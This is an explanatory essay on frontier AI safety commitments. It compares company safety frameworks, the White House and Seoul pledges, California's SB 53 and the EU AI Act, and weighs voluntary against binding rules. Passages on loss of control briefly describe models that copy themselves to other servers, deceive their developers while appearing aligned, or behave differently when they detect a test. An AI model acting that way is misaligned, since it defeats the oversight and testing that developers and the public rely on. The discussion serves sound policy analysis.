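# Voluntary and Mandatory Safety Commitments for Frontier AI Companies

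## What frontier AI safety commitments are

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. They cover which dangers a company will test for, which safeguards it will apply, and when it will hold a model back. Some companies make these promises individually, in documents they write and publish. Companies have also made them jointly, at the urging of governments, and since 2025 a few legislatures have begun to turn parts of them into legal duties. People who work on AI policy disagree about how far to rely on the promises and how much the law needs to require.

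A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the usual examples. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a joint pledge by sixteen companies, covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition keeps up with the technology, but someone has to judge which models meet it. California's 2025 law, SB 53, uses a criterion that is easier to measure, covering models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. However, Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer. A threshold based on operations can therefore miss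 models that nearly everyone in the field would call frontier models.

### The risks the companies single out

The companies' commitments mostly concern severe harm, on the scale of a disease outbreak or the failure of essential services. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) surveyed the companies' documents in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and found that most concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour.

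The weapons in question are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). The worry is that a model could give a person with little training guidance that until now only an expert could give. For cyberattacks, the worry is that a model could automate breaking into computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways nobody intended and that people cannot readily stop. It is the hardest of these dangers to test for directly, so companies look for abilities that might lead to it. One is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and earns money to keep running. Another is a model's ability to deceive its developers while appearing to share their aims. Many companies also watch for models that can do AI research at an expert's level, since these could make AI development too fast for people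 to check the results.

Each company chooses which risks to list. Cohere, a Canadian developer, focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while the chipmaker Nvidia includes unlawful discrimination at scale alongside weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less emphasis across the documents, although both are prominent risks.

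### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which a company publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks and identifies nine elements that recur in them.

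All twelve companies describe safeguards on the use of a released model, some form of oversight, and a way of revising the framework. Eleven describe how they will protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model; anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's controls. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which new safeguards become necessary. Nine state when they will test, and nine state conditions under which they would not release a model. Eight give conditions for halting development. Seven, the fewest for any element, say they intend to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Otherwise, a dangerous model can pass because the tests didn't reveal what it can do.

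These counts show only whether a passage is present, and the passages vary considerably in how firmly they commit the company. Amazon's development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, whereas xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

### One commitment, from threshold to safeguard

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated dangerous capability, then stated safeguards will be in place. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contains a clear example for weapons. (Anthropic has since replaced that version; METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.)

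The "if" is a threshold that Anthropic calls CBRN-3. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them.

The next step is to test the model. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. It also tested whether the model could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory biology.

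The "then" is a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Its deployment standard requires the company to control and monitor how people use the model, and its security standard requires it to guard the weights against theft. The company also makes a pause commitment, a promise that if the safeguards are not ready in time, it will stop training or releasing models until they are.

OpenAI's required safeguards depend on which of two capability thresholds a model reaches. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release. At "Critical", where a model could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Safeguards during development matter because an unreleased model can still be stolen.

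Deciding whether a model has crossed these thresholds still takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic's threshold depends on the word "significantly", which its definition does not quantify. OpenAI's equivalent is "meaningful" help to novices, though it specifies that the comparison is with a person who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Safety rules in aviation and nuclear power often give a figure for acceptable risk, but Bengio and colleagues observe that AI companies' frameworks typically do not.

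The tests are uncertain too. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a good result may only show how a model behaves when it detects a test. In 2025 several companies announced either that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold or that it had set off an early warning, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is more cautious than waiting for proof that the model is dangerous, but it depends on companies being candid about what their tests failed to settle.

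### From the White House pledges to the White House accord

The main steps so far are these:

- In July 2023 seven American companies made joint safety pledges at the White House.
- In September 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- In May 2024 sixteen companies from several continents promised, at a summit in Seoul, to publish frameworks of their own.
- The European Union's first duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).
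- In September 2026 six companies signed a new White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding", with no enforcement mechanism, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Later promises build on the pledges made in 2023 and 2024. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which contains eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies agreed to test systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share what they learned about managing risks, to guard unreleased model weights, and to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, to report publicly what their systems can and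 cannot do, to study risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. In September 2023 Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined, and the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

In these pledges, the companies promised to test their models, but *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) pointed out that the text did not explain how the results would affect the decision to release a model. The pledges also did not say how a company should decide whether to let anyone download a model's weights, an issue on which Meta disagreed with most of the other companies.

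The Seoul commitments filled much of that gap. All seven companies from the first White House round signed them, as did Cohere and IBM from the second. The other seven original signatories were xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and Naver, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and G42, and China's Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it chose them, and to specify what it would do if a model reached them. The companies also agreed that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

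The twenty signatories were to publish frameworks along these lines by the next summit, in France in February 2025. By December 2025, METR had counted frameworks from twelve of them.

The Seoul text gives the companies considerable discretion. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

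### Five questions to ask of any rule

Most rules fall somewhere between fully voluntary and fully mandatory. Five questions help show where a rule falls: who writes it, who tests the models, who sees the results, who can punish a breach, and who can change the rule or withdraw from it. The table applies these questions to the 2023 White House commitments, SB 53, and the part of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models.

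| | White House commitments, 2023 | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The companies and the White House, by agreement | The legislature sets the topics; each company writes its own framework | EU legislators |
| Who tests? | The company, partly with independent experts | The company, with outside assessors if it chooses | The company; the European Commission may also test |
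| Who sees the result? | Anyone, but only what the company decides to report | The public, through documents the company must publish | The European Commission |
| Who can punish a breach? | Nobody, under any set procedure | California's attorney general | The European Commission |
| Who can change or leave it? | Each company, at will | A company can revise its framework, but only legislators can lift the duty to have one | EU legislators; a company can leave only by keeping its models off the EU market |

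It was unclear from the beginning how companies would be punished for breaking voluntary commitments. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the White House had no exact plan for holding companies to their word. Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, promised to use "every lever" of the federal government, and added that legislation was needed.

SB 53 is a form of co-regulation, in which companies write the detailed rules and the law requires, checks or enforces them. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The company still sets the thresholds in its framework, so the commitments the law enforces can be weak.

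The AI Act is more mandatory. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers, The Next Web reported that month. But companies still do much of the testing, and they can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the Act. Requiring companies to get a regulator's licence before releasing any model would be more mandatory still.

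A company's own staff, a government laboratory, or an outside firm with brief access can test a model. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside the company, could also do so.

Companies' freedom to withdraw from a commitment matters because they face a collective action problem, in which all of them might be better off if all held back, but each gains by not doing so. Some companies allow for this with a competitor clause, which lets them relax their safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones.

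### What the debate turns on

Where people think frontier AI belongs on this scale depends on three arguments. First, a company that profits from releasing a product has a conflict of interest when it judges the product's safety, and critics doubt that it will reliably decide against its own interest. Second, competition may start a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safety effort for fear of losing ground to rivals that do the same. Defenders of voluntary rules hope instead for a race to the top, in which one company's safety practices push the others to match them. Third, the main argument for leaving the rules to companies is iteration speed, or how quickly rules can be revised in light of experience. A law passed too early may lock in safeguards that turn out not to work.

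## The case for letting companies commit first and legislate later

Most people who designed safety frameworks expected laws to follow. METR wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that set out the general idea, that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

Supporters of starting with voluntary rules argue that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work. In their view, the companies have the models and much of the expertise, and they can change a document far more quickly than a legislature can change a law. A law written too early may require the wrong test and then be hard to repeal. If companies first practise under their own rules, legislators will later have a draft that companies have already tried.

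Some of the main advocates have a stake in the matter. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, says he works at Anthropic and helped draft its policy. Nearly all the main advocates also concede more to their critics than the summary above suggests.

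### What nobody knows about testing

Karnofsky compares AI with nuclear power, where American regulators quantify the chance of one well-defined kind of event, damage to the reactor core that releases radioactivity. Nobody can yet do this for the risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. It is unclear which steps in making one a model could help with, how much it would help, and whether a graduate student or a terrorist group would gain more from it. When Karnofsky wrote, there were also no past cases or accident statistics to study.

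In an earlier primer, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky describes the experiment that would settle the question. Researchers would give capable people with no relevant training some money, basic equipment and an AI model, and ask them to produce and release a weapon. A control group would get everything except the model. Nobody can run this experiment, so testers approximate it. They can set novices laboratory tasks that use a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play a future model over chat to find out where novices get stuck. Most often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is much cheaper.

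The most common tests are cheap to run but easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous. A model that passes may be dangerous, or it may have memorised similar questions. The tests have therefore become less informative as models have improved and begun to pass them. METR acknowledged in 2023 that testers might never find measures that catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

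Ignorance on this scale doesn't by itself favour voluntary rules. Karnofsky observes that some people cite it as a reason to halt AI development until risk management matures, and others as a reason to delay regulation and let development continue. He finds both options unappealing because risk management took decades to mature in other industries. He would rather start with rough rules and improve them in use, and he sees a role for companies in that process.

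### Iteration speed

Karnofsky likens the early frameworks to a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for a first version just good enough to try out and learn from. The companies described them similarly. Google DeepMind called its 2024 framework "exploratory", OpenAI labelled its own "Beta", and Anthropic said it would almost certainly have to revise its policy rapidly.

A company can publish a framework, find while testing a model that part of it doesn't work, and publish a better one. Every amendment to a law means another political fight, possibly with a different balance of power from the one that passed it. Legislators could instead set up an agency to write and revise the rules, but Karnofsky points out that this is also hard to undo, since it gives particular people powers that may take another political fight to remove. *Starting With Private Sector Commitments*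 (2023), the Center for Data Innovation's statement welcoming that year's White House pledges, made the same comparison between legislation and "soft law", meaning rules without legal force.

Karnofsky would rather critics ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it ever resolves the open questions it lists, than complain that the framework is vague. He was not very impressed by companies' progress himself, finding few public updates by the end of 2024.

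The comparison with software has a weakness. Software companies iterate well because their products fail publicly, often and with little harm, and users complain. A safeguard against engineered pandemics is supposed never to fail in that way. Companies can learn from their own tests and from people they hire to break their safeguards, but these sources provide less information than frequent customer complaints, and the company decides how hard to look for failures.

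A company can also weaken a framework as quickly as it can strengthen it, and the history of Anthropic's pause commitment shows that revisions can loosen a promise. The argument from iteration speed therefore holds only if companies mostly use their freedom to improve the rules.

### Laws that are hard to undo

In the essay *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit of February 2025, Wildeford cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. The act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Wildeford notes that full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years, with lawsuits adding further delay, and that they have held up clean energy projects. The act's procedures now sometimes work against its sound purpose.

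SB 53's computing threshold is already a smaller example in AI, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against having a statute at all. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, because it would leave detailed technical standards out of the law and license independent organisations to judge whether each developer's framework is adequate. Karnofsky similarly suggests that legislators could require companies to publish their risk management practices and have outsiders audit them, while leaving the details to the companies. Legislators could also fund expert institutes that can only advise at first, and give them more powers if they earn credibility. Someone who fully accepts the dangers of premature rules can therefore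 still support some legislation now.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, companies, customers and whole industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

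People who want to delay legislation usually argue that if legislators know too little in the early years, they will probably regulate badly, and that they would learn something from a few years of company practice.

Delaying legislation also carries risks. While legislators wait, AI companies grow richer and more influential, and more businesses come to rely on their models. A duty that would have cost a developer little in 2023 may now threaten a large product line, and the developer has more money to spend on opposing it. Waiting for good evidence could also mean waiting until the danger is present. Karnofsky himself recognises that firm answers about some risks may arrive only after models that clearly pose them exist, "at which point the risks may be significant".

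Company practice can become entrenched too. Once a developer has organized its tests, staff and contracts around a threshold it chose, that threshold becomes the obvious starting point for any law, even if it was a poor choice.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Voluntary frameworks fit that advice very well because a company can correct one whenever it likes, but this also makes them hard for anyone else to rely on. The dilemma gives some support to early, reversible measures that impose little burden, but none to waiting and doing nothing. Such measures could include modest laws as well as company promises.

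### A tested draft for legislators

METR called voluntary policies a "testbed" for later regulation and sketched how the transition might go. Several developers would adopt reasonably strong policies. Outsiders would compare and criticise them while the companies worked out the practical details of running the tests. Eventually more than one developer would have a policy that had worked in practice, and regulators could borrow from those policies and hire the people who had carried them out. METR did not think the law should simply copy the companies, and expected outsiders to want higher standards.

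Karnofsky put rough dates on a similar sequence in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. Over the next year or two, more institutions would publish if-then commitments, and formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. In "two or so years", or around now, policymakers might be able to base regulations on the commitments that had proved practical. He also wrote that the law should be stricter than the rules companies would choose for themselves, and that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

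Hubinger also argues that governments are very good at dealing with an industry in which 80 per cent of the players have committed to safety standards and the remaining 20 per cent are "charging ahead recklessly", because the remedy is obvious. Legislators only have to require every company to follow a rule that most already follow, and those companies have a reason to support the law.

If-then commitments also make agreement easier. People who think dangerous models are imminent can support the same commitment as people who think they are decades away, because the first group expects it to restrict companies soon and the second expects it to require little beyond testing. Hubinger thinks companies and governments will accept strict conditions on future models more readily than limits on current ones, because they would be giving up only potential value. But if companies make a commitment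 easily because it requires no immediate sacrifice, they may drop it just as easily once it does.

Hubinger's own plan shows a further difficulty with relying on a draft from the companies. He distinguishes tests of whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried from tests of whether it would try. In 2023 he thought that careful engineers could do the first kind reliably and that nobody knew how to do the second. He planned for frameworks to leave an explicit gap for the second kind of test, which companies would have to fill before building models that might be able to take control from people, or else stop scaling up. A commenter replied that in the published policies, this part amounted to companies asking to be trusted to work it out later. A legislator who adopts such a framework gets a tried procedure for the easier cases but still has no test for the hardest one.

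Voluntary practice can gain some legal force without legislation. Wildeford, citing work on tort law by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, explains that courts often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what comparable companies do. If most frontier developers adopt a safeguard and experts regard it as sound, a developer that skips it will find it harder to argue in court that it took reasonable care. This works only after someone has suffered harm and sued, or can at least credibly threaten to sue.

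### The comparison with aviation

Wildeford's main precedent for this sequence is aviation. By his account, airlines first adopted safety practices and technical standards voluntarily, through industry associations, and these later became the basis for Federal Aviation Administration rules. He sees AI on the same path. Anthropic's policy was one company's effort, and the White House and Seoul commitments brought governments in. The practices that work should then become industry best practice, and legislators can make them compulsory if too few companies follow them or if they prove inadequate.

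Aviation is a good example of industry and government developing rules together, but not of a government waiting for an industry to mature before regulating it. Congress made the licensing of pilots and aircraft a federal matter in 1926, when passenger airlines in the United States were barely getting started. The industry had pressed for the law, partly because it wanted the public to trust flying.

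Wildeford sees limits to the comparison with aviation. He notes that aviation standards developed over decades, whereas AI systems regularly go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. People could also learn from aviation accidents, as they did from dam failures. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapsed at Austin in 1911 and killed 78 people. A sufficiently bad AI failure might leave nobody able to pass a law afterward. He concludes that governments may have to act earlier than they normally would, and accept a higher risk of making bad trade-offs.

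I find this last concession hard to square with a long voluntary phase.

If flying became safe largely through the study of crashes, then aviation supports the claim that industry practice can shape law, but it gives little reason to think that waiting as long would be safe with AI.

### How one company might pull the others upward

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive explains how the race to the top is supposed to work, starting with recruitment (Amodei, 2026).

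When a candidate turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the new recruit to tell those companies why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Nobody has to negotiate or enforce an agreement, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

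This can work only for practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see and care about, such as publishing a framework. It mostly can't work for how strictly a company interprets an ambiguous test result, and a rival might match the framework without matching the effort behind it. Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he runs Anthropic, which benefits from the story. Other developers published frameworks after Anthropic did, but the Seoul pledge gave many of them a separate reason to.

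Amodei admits the strategy has a tension: a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads the field, but staying ahead also speeds the field up. He calls the race to the bottom "very real" and presents the race to the top as a counterweight. He evidently doesn't think the counterweight is enough, because the same essay outlines legislation that would cover risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development.

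Karnofsky's version of the race to the top relies less on reputation. If companies may build and release powerful models only with strong safeguards, being good at safeguards helps a company get to market first. That incentive is only as strong as the rule behind it, so it would work better under a law than under a voluntary commitment.

### Voluntary rules instead of law

Other supporters of voluntary rules do not want them to lead to legislation. After the September 2026 accord, Duball reported that the United States would "stick to a self-regulatory framework" for major developers. The companies agreed to internal controls and independent audits, and President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

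Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued for light regulation, warning that rigid rules could stifle a fast-moving technology before people fully understand its benefits. In a Cato statement, his colleague Kevin Frazier backed a federal framework under which states would keep enforcing existing laws but stop regulating AI "out of fear". Existing laws do cover some misuse of AI. Wildeford cites a political consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting. Regulators fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on robocalls.

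Both camps appeal to uncertainty, but about different things. METR and Karnofsky worry that nobody knows which tests and safeguards work, which research could eventually resolve. Londoño worries that regulation might prevent benefits, and better tests for dangerous abilities would not show how large those benefits are. Advances in testing should therefore make METR and Karnofsky more willing to support legislation, but may not change Londoño's position.

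The administration and Cato are both less hands-off than this may suggest. In June 2026 the administration set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models through an executive order (Liu 2026). The same month, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it effectively restricted the deployment of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the September accord binding.

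Londoño wants voluntary schemes to be open to inspection. When reports emerged that the White House would not publish its testing framework, he objected in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) that the public would have no way of knowing what the government had tested or what it had found. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he called the September accord a positive step in many ways, but one that left other questions unanswered.

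### Whether voluntary rules put off the law

This second camp makes an old objection to the first more pressing, namely that voluntary rules may give politicians a reason never to legislate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, which on balance favours company frameworks, warns that developers who appear safety-conscious could make regulation seem less necessary, and that policymakers might come to rely on them too much. A commenter on Hubinger's post feared that policymakers would get too rosy a picture of the frameworks, and added that respected groups make a moratorium or a licensing regime less likely when they call it unrealistic.

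METR added the passage about regulation a month after publishing its post, because readers had complained that the post might seem to offer the policies as a replacement for regulation.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind the policies, gave the fullest reply in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He argues that voluntary policies make effective regulation more likely because they show legislators what companies can already do, give critics something definite to attack, and help to establish that serious precautions may be necessary. He adds that he had mostly seen people propose them where the likely alternative was less action, not a law. He says he would have "significant reservations" about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

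Three years later the record is mixed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the kind of document that METR proposed in 2023, and legislators probably would have been slower to write that requirement if no company had produced one. At the federal level, however, three years of company frameworks led to another voluntary accord. A reader who returned to Hubinger's post concluded that companies had adopted the voluntary policies but that regulation mostly hadn't followed, except perhaps in Europe. None of this shows what would have happened without the frameworks. Congress might have passed a law sooner, or it might have done nothing and left the companies with no published rules.

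The advocates could have guarded against the objection better by saying when the voluntary phase should end. Karnofsky argued that regulation should come once the practices had matured, and Wildeford that it should come if companies failed to follow the practices or the practices proved inadequate. A company can dispute either condition for years by arguing that the science is too young or that the next version of its framework will fix the problem. Karnofsky's tentative date of about 2026 is harder to dispute, and some companies are no longer asking for more time. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed a federal framework five months before Amodei set out his own principles for legislation.

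## The case for binding rules now

By June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a law that would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block any that present unacceptable risks, including Anthropic's. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that detailed legislation would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic instead supported disclosure laws such as SB 53. He decided that disclosure was no longer enough after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security.

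Other people have asked for binding rules since the first frameworks appeared. They usually combine two arguments about separate problems. One is that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges its own model, which would make it a poor judge even if it had no rivals. The other is that no company can hold back alone, since even one with perfect motives would find it hard to stop while others carried on.

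### A company that marks its own test

Under a typical framework, one company sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets an unclear result, bears the cost of stopping and can amend the rule. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, writes in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, written after the Seoul summit, accepts that frameworks are useful as one layer of protection among several, but warns that the profit motive can erode safety practices even at well-intentioned companies. Toner and McCauley (2024) drew a similar lesson from their time on OpenAI's board in *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*.

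A company's interest can affect a test result without anyone cheating. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023) quotes a threshold that METR's founders once proposed for biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold when most people with any life sciences degree could use the model to develop a weapon about as well as specialists with PhDs can without it. A company that adopted this threshold might give twenty biology graduates its model and a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, and nine of them might reach the specialists' standard.

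Nine out of twenty is 45 per cent, which falls short of "most". But with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 per cent. Three of the eleven who failed dropped out in the first week. If the company counts them as failures, the model stays below the threshold. If it leaves them out, nine of seventeen succeeded, or 53 per cent, and the model crosses it. Researchers use both methods, and the framework doesn't specify either. The company could repeat the trial with two hundred people, but that would take months, and customers are already asking for the finished model.

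People tend to check an unwelcome result harder than a welcome one. Suppose a company's threshold is "most" and its first calculation gives 53 per cent. Someone will ask whether it was right to leave out the dropouts, a question perhaps nobody would raise if the figure were 45 per cent. Each check may be sound, but the staff bias the result by choosing when to stop checking. If the result is still unwelcome, the company can rewrite the threshold and credibly justify the change by pointing out that "most" was arbitrary.

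Campos similarly objects that the threshold itself comes with no explanation of why a majority matters, or of whether it would be acceptable if a tenth of these graduates could make a weapon. He wants companies to state the probability of harm they would accept. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic called one danger "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. If an "unlikely" disaster happens, nobody can tell whether the company managed the risk badly or was unlucky.

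Several developers adopted precautionary safeguards in 2025 against their immediate interest, which is some evidence in the companies' favor. But they could still release their models with those safeguards in place. The conflict of interest is most severe when the only safe decision is to release nothing, and a good record in cases that demanded less of the companies is little evidence of how they would act in that one.

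A company can reduce the problem by itself. It can fix in advance how it will count dropouts, or let outsiders interpret the result. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard account of accountability that helps to show where this runs out. An overseer must be able to see what the company does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Invited reviewers may get the first two for as long as the company wants them there. They don't get the power to impose consequences, and even a well-designed voluntary arrangement can't easily supply it. (Whether an assessor whom the company pays can be independent is a further difficulty.)

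### Holding back alone

Suppose a company is honest, the test result is clear, and the model is dangerous. Wasil (2023), in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, gives the example of a Company A that needs two years to work out how to control its system and believes Company B is two months behind.

If company A pauses for two years, company B reaches the point where A stopped two months into the pause. The pause then delays the danger by only two months and leaves the lead to a company that A considers less careful, so A might well continue. A company that cares deeply about safety and trusts itself more than its rivals may have an especially strong reason to do so.

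*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers. The company may then lose the investors who would have paid for the computing power to train its next model. It could keep its standards but become irrelevant. Formal race models cover this process in more detail.

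Wasil's main objection is that safety frameworks give companies permission to keep running this race. A company promises to run tests, and in return it expects to be allowed to continue. He points out that both METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy contained competitor clauses, and reads these as an admission that companies will break their promises when a rival worries them enough.

Campos calls this the "white knight clause". A company that invoked it would have to justify doing so to its board, its employees and state authorities, and Anthropic's version was weaker than the one METR suggested. But Campos doubts that any company would regard itself as the irresponsible one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all argue that they need to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral argue that spreading the technology widely keeps power from concentrating. Any company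 could therefore invoke the clause, although it is meant for responsible ones.

The charge is partly unfair, because companies were racing before they had frameworks, and a race with tests is better than one without. Wasil is more convincing when he says a promise with a competitor clause can't end the race, because the promise stops applying just when holding back is hardest.

A rule that binds both A and B would help. The companies can't easily make one, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Campos suggests that each company instead promise to follow stricter measures if every other developer above a certain size does the same, enforcement is reliable, and the government approves an exception to antitrust law. A company wouldn't have to do anything under this promise while its rivals refused. This makes the promise a useful test of sincerity, since a company that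 blames its rivals for its own lax safeguards should be happy to sign it.

### Harm to people outside the company

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Pollution is the usual example. If a frontier AI model helped someone engineer a pandemic, most of the people killed would not be shareholders in the company that built the model.

Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $1 billion but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and releasing the model looks profitable to it. Lawyers call a company that couldn't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof", and Thomas expects AI companies to discount catastrophic risks for this reason. Insurance doesn't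 cover the rest of the damage. Thomas notes that the pool of private insurers covering American nuclear plants offers policies of $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

Honest testing doesn't solve this problem. The company in the example could measure the risk perfectly and still find it worth taking.

Benefits also reach people outside the company. If the model were worth $20 billion to its users, releasing it would be right on these figures, and a regulator who considered only the danger would wrongly oppose it. The externality makes a company's profit a poor guide to whether a risk is worth taking, particularly when the worst outcome would cost far more than the company is worth, but it doesn't prove that companies always take too much risk.

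Campos also argues that no company should decide whether society runs a higher risk of catastrophe. In nuclear power, a public regulator sets the limit on risk, and American reactor designs must keep expected core damage below once in 10,000 years. According to Wasil, some AI executives have put the chance that AI causes a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. He observes that nobody would let technology executives run a nuclear plant or a laboratory for dangerous viruses without oversight. Thomas cites polling in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slowed.

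### Which rule answers which problem

The two main arguments support different rules. Embedding evaluators at a single company would reduce bias in how that company interprets its test results, but would not constrain its rivals. A common standard would formally bind all of them, but if each company certified its own compliance, it could compete by interpreting the standard more leniently than the others. Companies that were falling behind would have more reason to do this. In practice, a rule against racing therefore also needs someone independent to judge compliance.

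SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a cautious company can remain at a disadvantage. The September 2026 accord does less. Six companies made the same promise, and each will judge whether it has kept it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

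Amodei's proposal goes further towards solving both problems. A qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release because of risks in those four areas. Wasil prefers a global ban on training above a set amount of computing power. This avoids arguments about how to interpret a test, because inspectors only have to measure computing power. But like SB 53's threshold, the cap would miss some frontier models unless it were lowered regularly.

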